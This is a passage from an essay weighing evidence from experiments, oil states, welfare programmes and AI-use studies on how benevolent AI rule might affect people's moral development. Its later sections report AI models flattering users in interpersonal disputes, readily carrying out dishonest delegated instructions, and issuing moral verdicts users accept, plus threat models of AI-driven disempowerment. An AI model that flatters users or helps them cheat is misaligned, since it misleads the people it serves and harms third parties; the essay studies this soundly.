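The other studies suggest when the problem arises. Granulo and colleagues asked some people to imagine an algorithm that helped evaluate workers' performance and others one that helped plan their schedules. Only the evaluating algorithm made people less willing to help, even though a human manager was using it. In a survey of transport and logistics workers, those who regularly spent time with colleagues didn't show the same drop in helpfulness.

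A provider might therefore do little harm of this kind by running the trains and paying everyone the same income, but more by grading every pupil and rating every carer. In the Munich experiment, people did their own work just as well under a machine but gave less to others. If a whole society behaved this way, it would be rather like Rawls's private society.

### What half an hour can show about a lifetime

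These games are good at isolating causes. When a computer decides at random whose votes to count, differences in upbringing can't explain the average difference between the groups. The better experiments therefore show that how a rule is adopted can change behaviour within minutes, even when the rule stays the same. So a provider couldn't assume that its subjects would respond only to the quality of its rules.

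But the participants' characters were already formed before the experiments began. Most of the students at Brown had presumably grown up expecting to vote, and may have disliked being overruled for that reason. Tyran and Feld found in Switzerland that mild penalties worked much better when people had voted for them. Vollan and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and found more cooperation under imposed rules. Markussen and Tyran take this as a sign that culture affects how people respond to a vote, though they also cite positive results from Uganda, Indonesia and Egypt.

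If upbringing explains the Chinese result, later generations who had always lived under the provider's imposed rules might follow them better than rules they had voted for. An experimenter who measured only cooperation would not notice anything wrong. But upbringing is a guess about the cause, since Switzerland and China differ in many other ways.

There is a little evidence on whether the effects last. Kamei (2016), in *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change*, found that people who had successfully voted for a cooperative rule could remain more cooperative later, when someone imposed a rule on them. This suggests that people under AI rule who decide some things for themselves might also cooperate more where the provider decides. But in a 2017 experiment, participants inherited a system of penalties from an earlier group, which had either voted for it or received it without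 a vote. Those who inherited it from voters cooperated no more than the others. The benefit may be limited to the people who made the choice, in which case each generation would need to make some decisions of its own.

Games can also reveal habits that people have outside the laboratory. The Ugandan farmers faced a similar temptation in ordinary life, because each could gain by selling crops privately to a middleman instead of through the association. Farmers who deferred more to the monitor in the game also tended to cooperate more in their association. The game therefore probably revealed a lasting habit they already had, rather than creating one in a few rounds.

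Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the permanence of the provider's rule. A student whose vote the computer ignored went home about half an hour later, with about $25 in earnings, to a country with elections. People living under the provider, and their grandchildren after them, would lose every argument on which the provider insisted.

A better experiment would run for months. An AI could manage a real shared budget for several housing cooperatives, and some of the cooperatives could make binding decisions about part of it. The researchers could then reduce the monitoring, let an error favour each cooperative at the expense of strangers, and see who reported it and what reasons they gave. They could also let members change the rules in ways that would cost those members money. This would test all four signs, though still only in adults who had grown up under another kind of government.

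## Evidence from autocracies, oil states and welfare programmes

Populations have grown up depending on rulers they couldn't remove, and millions of people in democracies depend on welfare offices they have little influence over. Evidence about these people covers decades, while the laboratory games last half an hour. But it is worse at isolating causes, because the rulers also jailed their critics, many people left, and hardly anyone was assigned to a government at random.

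### Patriots with a right to a job

The United Arab Emirates is probably the closest present-day example of a comfortable people whose rulers provide for them. It is a federation of seven monarchies, founded in 1971 and made rich by oil. Massimo writes in *For the Emirates, an à la carte Enlightenment?* that its citizens "neither vote nor pay tax", although the rulers had begun to let a hand-picked electorate choose half of an advisory council. Many citizens also expected the state to employ them.

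The rulers also came to want citizens who were patriotic, civic-minded and keen on business, but they did not offer them a share in government. In *Bedouins into Bourgeois*, Jones (2017) studied a campaign to produce such citizens and interviewed a ruling monarch about it.

The campaign included a reform of some public schools, which taught pupils that hard work and enterprise were ways of serving the nation. *Innovators…for the Nation?* measures the reform's effects using surveys of 2,001 young people from 2011 and 2012. It compares the gap between younger and older year groups in the reformed schools with the same gap in schools without the reform. Suppose that younger pupils were 10 points more patriotic than older ones in the reformed schools, but only 4 points more in the others. The method would attribute the remaining 6 points to the reform. This accounts for any fixed difference between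 the two types of school, but it assumes that without the reform the age gaps would have been the same in both.

Pupils in the reformed schools became more nationalistic. They also became much more likely to say that citizens have a right to a government job and less willing to take the risk of starting a business, which was the opposite of what the rulers wanted. Jones calls them "entitled patriots". Al-Rasheed, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, reports that the wider campaign also increased young people's civic pride and interest in voluntary work.

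The comparison can't show that being provided for makes people feel entitled, because pupils in both types of school lived under the same rulers and could expect the same benefits. Their schooling differed, and Jones blames its nationalism. Teenagers who are often told how precious they are to the nation may well decide that it owes them a government job. A provider might therefore encourage responsibility by flattering its subjects less.

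The surveys also leave out the people who would best test a sense of justice. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, many of them low-paid labourers, and some residents are stateless. Al-Rasheed complains that both groups are missing from the campaign and from the book. Citizens can feel pride and volunteer while holding a morality of association that extends only to fellow citizens. Asking young Emiratis what they thought they owed the men building their museums would have been more revealing.

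The campaign didn't set off demands for democracy, but this may reflect fear rather than comfortable people not missing a vote. Al-Rasheed points out that since 2011 the authorities had detained around a hundred educated citizens simply for demanding political representation and rights. Pupils who answered a survey in those years had good reason to be careful, and the research still found some desire for political involvement.

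CSIS's *Manufacturing New Loyalties in the UAE* describes later interviews in which young people in one of the poorer emirates said they planned to serve the nation by studying subjects such as law and space science. They saw their studies as their main patriotic duty. Their public spirit seems real, but the ruler decides what the public needs, and the government announces each year which specialisms it wants. This suggests that a provider could get its subjects to contribute willingly without their ever forming a view about what justice required.

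### Whether people watch money they didn't pay

Political scientists call the Emirates a rentier state, meaning one that gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its people. A common theory about such states is that people who pay no taxes don't ask for representation and don't much care how the government spends its money.

Laura Paler tested the second half of this in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Java, Indonesia. A public awareness campaign encouraged randomly chosen participants to think of the district's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. Some also received fuller information about how the district was spending it. When people knew little about the spending, those in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and take action against its leaders.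 When they knew more, the windfall group cared as much about misuse as the tax group did.

Jonathan Weigel studied actual taxes in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). The provincial government sent tax collectors to some of 356 neighbourhoods in a large Congolese city, again chosen at random. Most residents had never paid a formal tax before. Only 11.6% paid where the collectors came, but political participation there rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. Residents participated by going to town hall meetings or handing in evaluations of the government, which cost the average participant about a day's household income.

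However, in six experiments in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin and colleagues found little evidence that people demand less from a government that spends oil or aid money (*Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability*, 2020).

The safest reading is that taxes draw people's attention to government, and that good information can have some of the same effect. A provider that published readable accounts might therefore have quite watchful subjects, even if they paid no taxes. But Paler's participants could vote out the head of their district, and Mill would expect people to stop reading accounts that they could not act on.

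People can watch how a government spends money without having a sense of justice. Someone who guards the budget because it used to be their own money is protecting their own interests, which is reasonable but falls well short of Rawls's morality of principles. The windfall group in Java is more interesting because they objected to the misuse of money that nobody had taken from them, though as residents they still stood to lose by it.

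Comparisons between whole countries are harder to interpret. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and concluded that oil doesn't make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil has made countries less democratic since about 1980, after governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. All these comparisons face a selection problem, since a country may depend on oil because bad government has ruined the rest of its economy.

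Generosity doesn't reliably keep people quiet either. Okruhlik argues in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* (1999) that oil wealth doesn't have to lead to any particular social outcome, and traces opposition in Saudi Arabia to how the state spent the money. Where Gulf populations have been quiet, the reason may be fear rather than benefits. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reports survey data from Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar suggesting that governments can frighten people into inaction by stressing threats and sowing distrust between communities, even while benefits shrink. It adds that this costs less than welfare.

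### AI wealth as a new kind of oil

Several writers expect AI to turn ordinary countries into something like rentier states. Most governments depend on their people's taxes, so they have a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that if AI systems produce much of the wealth, states will depend on those systems instead, and "one of the major drivers of civic participation and democracy" may disappear.

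*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes the same argument more bluntly. They say powerful institutions look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the institutions' hold on power. AI that can do every job removes the first reason, and AI that can run a police force and an army removes most of the second. They think the effect will be stronger than that of oil, since oil runs out and still needs some workers.

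Not all oil states support such a gloomy forecast. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Oman. *The Intelligence Curse* itself quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had oil and gas income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, infant deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

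Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that AI would let a ruler spot and defeat almost any such threat, so autocrats would not need to buy anyone off.

This evidence concerns how rulers behave, and benevolent AI rule assumes good behaviour. The comparison still matters to the subjects' moral development, because a ruler's apparent motives affect how subjects understand what they receive. An Omani could suspect that the sultan provided hospitals to prevent unrest. An AI ruler with nothing to fear or gain could hardly be trying to placate its subjects, so they would have better reason than the people of any oil state to see goodwill in what it gives them. If Rawls is right that people respond to evident goodwill with trust and attachment, evidence from the Gulf may understate how attached an AI's subjects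 would become to it.

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed free. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before the discovery, with honest officials and a press that scrutinised them. A similar record may not always be enough to protect a democracy. Paz-Sawicki (2026), in *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?*, describes how Israel's gas industry hired 32 former public officials and acquired ties to much of the press. The prime minister then overrode the competition commissioner in the industry's favour. Paz-Sawicki suggests only that gas may have worsened an existing democratic decline, since other strains on Israel could also explain it.

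Current proposals for a public AI wealth fund draw on the Norwegian example. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the United States to take a 50% stake in the major AI companies, and objects that a model designed around oil suits such companies poorly. Even if that objection is right, ownership would change the moral relationship between the public and the provider. People who own a fund can demand to see its accounts and dismiss its managers, whereas people who receive a gift can thank the giver but have no such powers. A provider could call its payments dividends, but the term would mean little if the recipients couldn't dismiss the managers.

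### Welfare offices as lessons in government

Democracies offer a better test of whether provision itself makes people passive, because the same government runs very different programmes. Joe Soss compared two American programmes in *Lessons of Welfare* (1999). Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) gave cash to poor families, mostly single mothers, through caseworkers who had wide discretion and could call recipients in to explain themselves. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) paid people who had worked but no longer could, and largely left them alone once it accepted their claims.

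Soss interviewed people on both programmes at length. AFDC recipients had learned that complaining was useless and might annoy the person who controlled their money, and they assumed that the rest of government worked the same way. SSDI recipients were more likely to think officials would listen. In national survey data, AFDC recipients voted less than otherwise similar people, but SSDI recipients didn't.

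The two groups had led different lives, so selection could explain the difference. People who had held steady jobs may have been more confident in dealing with officials to begin with. But Soss found that AFDC recipients whose children were in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents seats on its councils, thought better of political participation than other AFDC recipients did.

Sarah Bruch, Myra Marx Ferree and Soss took up the selection problem in *From Policy to Polity* (2010). They used a survey that followed low-income parents in 20 American cities over several years, so they could account for earlier engagement. By then a stricter programme had replaced AFDC, with work requirements and penalties for breaking the rules. Parents on it became less engaged in civic and political life, while parents in Head Start became more engaged. All these programmes were for the poor, so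 the stigma of targeted help can't alone explain the difference. Bruch and colleagues attribute it to how the programmes used authority, with engagement growing where people had some say and falling where they were supervised.

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for American veterans of the Second World War to go to college or learn a trade. Suzanne Mettler surveyed veterans about half a century later for *Soldiers to Citizens* (2005). Those who had used these benefits reported joining about 50% more civic organisations in the postwar years than comparable veterans who hadn't, and taking part in about 30% more political activities. Mettler attributes the difference partly to education and partly to reciprocity. In her account, the programme treated veterans as respected citizens under the same rules as everyone else, and they felt they ought to give something back.

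This closely resembles the process Rawls describes, and it began with a large gift from the state. But the evidence has gaps. Mettler relied on elderly veterans' memories of the 1950s, and those who chose to study may have been more likely to join groups anyway. Local officials and colleges, especially in the South, often kept black veterans from using the benefits they were due. The veterans also received the benefits in exchange for serving in a war, and they came home to a country with many clubs and campaigns that needed members.

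Two further studies come close to ruling out selection. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein, 2019) found that coverage raised turnout in that November's election by about 7%, though the effect had disappeared by 2010. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Randall Akee and colleagues, 2020) studied families of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which began sharing casino profits among all its members in the 1990s. The payments did not affect whether parents voted in American elections, but they made children from the poorer families more likely to vote as adults.

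So being provided for does not seem to make people passive in itself, at least within democracies. How they are provided for seems to matter more. A provider that paid everyone automatically, by fixed rules and without caseworkers, would avoid most of what discouraged people on AFDC.

The provider couldn't avoid all of these effects. AFDC recipients learned from one office that speaking up changes nothing, and they generalised this, somewhat unfairly, to a government they could help vote out. Under the provider, the same belief would be accurate about the largest question, who governs, however courteous the service. The most encouraging programmes, Head Start and the GI Bill, worked among people who could use their new confidence in politics. Nearly all of these studies count votes, meetings and memberships, which don't establish a sense of justice, because someone can attend every meeting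 just to get more for their own street.

### Growing up under a party that provided

Communist governments in eastern Europe guaranteed jobs, housing and medical care, and nobody could vote them out. Germany looks like a good place to measure the effects of such rule, because the border of 1949 divided one nation into a communist east and a democratic west for forty years.

In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that years after reunification, East Germans were still much more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people. They estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. Wanting the state to provide needn't be a childlike attitude, since many Scandinavians want the same.

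Trust is closer to what Rawls's second law describes. East Germans trusted other people less than West Germans did just after reunification, and Helmut Rainer and Thomas Siedler reported in *Does Democracy Foster Trust?* (2009) that more than a decade of democracy hadn't raised their trust significantly. They link this lack of change to the unemployment and other losses that followed reunification, so the low trust isn't simply a legacy of the old regime.

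Surveillance by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, also explains some of this. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared counties with more and fewer informers in the 1980s. People from the heavily watched counties trusted others less and were less socially active after the regime fell. The informers were neighbours and colleagues, which would make people wary of friends. A provider that monitored people by machine might do less of this damage, but nobody has tested that.

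Dan Ariely, Ximena Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Two Different Economic Systems on Dishonesty*, had around 250 Berliners roll dice for money and report their own results. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but they could detect cheating in a group from an excess of high rolls. People with an East German background cheated about twice as much as those from the west, and those who had lived longer under the old system cheated more. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to observing people when enforcement stops. The sample is small, though, and shortages could explain the result. People who had needed favours and small deceptions to get building materials or a car may have learned habits that people wouldn't need if an AI ruler kept them well supplied.

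Germany is also a less clean natural experiment than it looks. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), by Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann, uses older records to show that the future east already had a larger working class, fewer churchgoers and more women in work before communism. About a fifth of its population then left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they were unlikely to be a random sample. Some of the apparent effect of growing up under the party must therefore come from differences in who lived there beforehand and who stayed.

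In the autumn of 1989, people raised under East Germany's ruling party brought it down. Around 70,000 of them marched through Leipzig on 9 October without knowing whether the police would shoot. After forty years of dependence on the state, they could still demand a say in how they were governed. But they could watch West German television every evening and see what they were missing, whereas people under a benevolent AI would have no richer and freer country next door.

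Surveys taken while an autocracy is still in power are even harder to use. In *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) asked some people in China directly about the regime. They asked others only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell whether they agreed with the one about the regime. Support was about 25 percentage points lower among those asked indirectly. People who grew up under a provider might really be as content as they said, or they might have learned the same caution about criticising it without being threatened.

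None of these governments was reliably benevolent, so their record doesn't show whether a kind ruler would do the same damage. *How Do Inclusionary and Exclusionary Autocracies Affect Ordinary People?* (2020), by Anja Neundorf, Johannes Gerschewski and Roman-Gabriel Olar, provides the best evidence on this. It uses surveys of 1.3 million people in 71 countries to compare generations that grew up under different autocracies which later fell. People raised under regimes that had spread benefits and influence widely were less supportive of democracy afterwards than people raised under regimes that had kept them for a few. Within a country, members of groups that had done well under the autocracy were also more critical of democracy than members of groups it had discriminated against.

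One possible explanation is that people who lost secure jobs when a regime fell blame the democracy that followed. They might have kept their faith in voting if the transition had gone better. Doubting democracy in a survey also doesn't make anyone dishonest or indifferent to strangers. Still, people who had lived under the generous autocracies cared less about equal political liberty, which is evidence against the hope that a ruler's kindness would remove the problem.

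## Evidence from how people treat today's AI systems

People already ask AI systems whether to leave a partner, who was right in a quarrel and how to word an apology. These requests show how people behave towards a machine that often has more information than they do and nearly always does what they ask, although they don't yet live under an AI that provides for them.

### Trusting AI and wanting it to rule

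How many people seem to want AI in government depends heavily on the survey question. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. A poll that autumn of 1,496 likely American voters under 40, published in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), tested a much bolder proposal. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public views of AI, runs online "Global Dialogues" with about a thousand people at a time. Its *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and a later ninth round included 1,103 people in 69 countries.

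| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | Do they trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives? | 58% do |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | Could AI make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives? | 37% agree |
| Rasmussen Reports | If AI keeps improving, would they support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an AI system control most policy decisions? | 41% support it, 49% oppose it |
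| Kennedy and colleagues | What role should AI play in "making decisions about how to govern the country"? | 4% say a big role, 23% a small one, 60% none |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | How would they most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% want an AI to decide for them, 49.7% want to decide with an AI explaining the issues |

(The Project's year in review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for the question about better decisions. That looks like a mix-up with the figure for trust, since its other reports all give about 37%.)

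The Rasmussen question is leading because it tells people that many Americans are unhappy with their officials before asking whether they would replace them. Even so, support fell only a little when the proposals became more drastic. In the same poll, 36% would let an AI system determine people's rights, including rights to speech and religious practice, and 35% would let one control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. Together these three proposals come close to benevolent AI rule. Some of the young voters who agreed may want such rule, and others may just have been expressing frustration.

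The ninth Global Dialogue is more useful because it asked the same group whether AI could decide better than their representatives and whether they wanted it to decide for them. About ten times as many people said yes to the first question as to the second. When asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected.

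That reason concerns standing rather than competence, as does Rawls's objection to the provider. But it excludes only AI rulers. A small group of people who command AI are also affected by what they decide, so someone could accept the reason and still not object to being ruled by them. The participants were also far from typical, since the Project recruits them online and two thirds were under 35.

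*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports surveys of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents were more supportive of AI that helps members of parliament decide than of AI that decides instead of them, and resistance to the second was especially strong in Britain. People who trusted the government were more willing to accept AI. This fits poorly with the theory that people turn to AI because they have given up on politicians, though people who trust a government may just trust it to use AI sensibly.

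Still, an AI ruler would have plenty of disillusionment to exploit. AP-NORC (2026) found that only 10% of adults in the United States think policymakers usually base their decisions on facts. Fear of AI may add to this disillusionment. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes experiments in the United States and Britain in which people expressed less trust in democratic institutions after researchers told them that AI replaces jobs. So people's attachment to self-government could weaken before any AI provider took over.

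### People who ask an AI what to do

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do with AI rather than surveying their general opinions of it. It used 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They couldn't read that many private conversations, so they had AI models do it. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. A larger one then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including how far the user treated the AI as an authority and handed over moral judgements to it. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard because the scales have only four levels, so the rates below are best read as rough estimates.

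The scale for treating AI as an authority comes closest to Rawls's first stage. Typical remarks range from "you're the expert on this" (mild) to "I submit to your wisdom completely" (severe). Severe cases were rare but occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. In some of them, people called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers also sorted 539 conversations by the role the user gave the AI. Expert or mentor was the most common role, and parent or partner was the least common. Some of these conversations involved role-play.

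So hardly anyone treats Claude as a child treats a parent. Seeing Claude as an expert is also quite different from Rawls's morality of authority. A patient who lets a doctor choose the antibiotic believes the doctor knows more, but doesn't feel guilty towards the doctor for forgetting a dose. Little in this study suggests that most users feel a duty to obey Claude.

Conversations about right and wrong are more worrying. People asked whether they had behaved badly, whether a partner was manipulating them and whether to end the relationship. In conversations rated moderate or severe for handing over moral judgement, Claude often answered with a verdict, calling someone "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom argued. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But the researchers found a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, handed-over moral judgement or handed-over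 decisions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Unlike the children in Rawls's first stage, these adults could assess the verdicts they got, but they often didn't appear to. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" at least cares about the answer, and may later ask friends or family too. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which users did this, because they saw each conversation on its own.

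In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell well below average when people had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but stayed above average when people had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A benevolent provider that used satisfaction to check whether it was doing its subjects good would therefore miss some of the harm it did.

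The risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have grown more dependent or more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Flattery and apologies

Rawls thinks that when people with a morality of association let a friend down, they want to admit it and put things right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that flattering advice makes people less inclined to do so.

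They first tested how much AI systems flatter, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. In all the chosen posts, other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. In one case from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

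In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people assigned an AI that took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right than people whose AI didn't, and half a point less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. Across the experiments, people trusted the AI more when it took their side and were more willing to use it again.

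Half a point on a scale is a modest effect, and the experiments measured only what people said they were willing to do, so they don't show how many apologies went unmade. They also had no comparison group that received no advice, so flattery may have made people more stubborn, or candid advice may have made them more willing to apologise. If candid advice contributed to the difference, an honest AI could be good for people's friendships.

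In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the flattering AI's replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the candid AI's did. This suggests how a candid AI might help. An AI that keeps asking how the sister might feel would give people practice at seeing things from another person's point of view, a skill Rawls expects them to learn from their associations.

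In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some people that the advice came from a human and others that it came from an AI. This did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. The damage therefore seems to come from flattery rather than from any special authority people grant to machines.

A chatbot's maker has a reason to allow flattery, since users enjoy it and could switch to another chatbot. A provider wouldn't need to please its subjects, because they would have nowhere else to go, and they would be more likely to flatter it than be flattered by it. These results are therefore weaker evidence about life under a provider than they first seem, though they would apply to a well-meaning provider that measured its success by its popularity.

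### Cheating through a machine

An assistant that acts for people raises a different problem from one that advises them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people let a machine report for them in tasks where they could gain by cheating. In one task, the machine reported a die roll, and people earned more when it reported a higher number.

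Some people instructed the machine by choosing accurate or upwardly biased data to train it on, and others by setting it a general goal, such as making profit or being honest. People asked for more cheating when they could use these indirect methods, which let them bring about a lie without telling the machine to lie. According to Köbis and colleagues, this held whether people had chosen to delegate or had to. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) reports that one participant who could write to the machine in ordinary language told it to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

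The researchers also compared AI models with human agents. People didn't always ask the models to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Rules that explicitly forbade cheating at the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't end it.

People who feel guilty in Rawls's sense can name the wrong they did, but that wrong is less obvious when they have only told a machine to "maximise profit". Indirect instructions like this may have made cheating easier for that reason, though the experiments don't establish what the participants felt.

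Suppose the household credited with double its allowance has an AI assistant that manages its accounts, and the family told it years ago to get them everything it could. The assistant keeps the money. Nobody in the family has decided to take anything from the strangers in the distant province, and the family may never hear about the overpayment. A provider could build assistants that always return overpayments, and the strangers would get their money, but the family still wouldn't have made a decision about justice. Human accountants who refuse to falsify a tax return at least make their clients notice what they are asking for.

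### AI that helps people argue with one another

Other experiments have used AI to bring people with opposing views closer together. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues had Americans who disagreed about gun control talk online. An AI assistant offered some of them more considerate ways to phrase a message before they sent it. According to the participants, the assistant improved the conversations. It also made people more willing to respect the other side's right to its opinion, though it didn't change their views on guns.

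Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in Britain, in small groups, each wrote down their opinion on a political question. An AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group could support, the members criticised it, and the AI revised it. Participants generally preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups often ended up less divided. The AI gave weight to the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's views.

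AI can also help more people write policy. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which people exchange views online, software picks out points that appeal to otherwise opposed groups, and an AI turns these into draft clauses. Experts and the public revise the draft before a final vote.

This is the most hopeful evidence for a provider that wants its subjects to mature. Taking up opposing points of view and looking for terms everyone could accept are close to what Rawls expects citizens and legislators to practise as they develop a morality of principles. Few people get much of that practice now, and a provider could offer it to everyone.

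People lose some of this practice when the AI does the work, though. In Tessler's groups, the AI did the hardest part, finding words that both sides could accept. A council member who has to do this for a valley about to flood may learn more than someone who ranks four drafts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a workshop where participants heard that deliberation works because people reflect, listen and change their minds, and that AI helps most when it improves that process. Some participants also warned that an AI moderator has real power, because it decides what to ask and how to report what people said.

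People may not want to take part, either. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described either AI-assisted or human-run deliberation to a representative sample of 1,850 Germans, and people were less willing to join when AI was involved. In the ninth Global Dialogue, however, 77.2% said that a personal AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them likelier to join in. Such a report appeals to self-interest, but it would at least get people to take part.

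In the same survey, 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. This is the discouragement Mill expected under a despot, and software can't remove it unless people also get to make decisions.

### Customers and children

People distinguish between an AI and the company behind it. In the Global Dialogues of 2025, 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the chatbot question was whether they act in people's best interests. That is roughly the goodwill that Rawls thinks attachment depends on. An AI that ruled in its own right might therefore start with more trust from its subjects than a group of executives who ruled through an AI. That trust might not last once the AI was ruling, since people were judging something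 that answers their questions and has no power over them.

That lack of power also limits what we can learn from users' deference. A person who tells Claude "you know better than me" can ignore its advice an hour later without consequence. Some users do depend on it heavily, and a few say they can't get through the day without it, but even they can turn to a friend, a court or another company's chatbot. Under a provider, someone who had lost the habit of judging for themselves would have a much harder time recovering it, because every institution they might turn to would be subject to the same ruler.

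Nearly all these studies are also about adults. The participants in Cheng's experiments were 38 on average, so they had spent decades settling quarrels without an AI to consult. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of with people. In the Global Dialogues survey, 80.7% of respondents thought AI was a valuable educational tool for children, but 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. Nobody has yet followed children who grew up confiding in an AI to see how they treat friends and strangers as adults.
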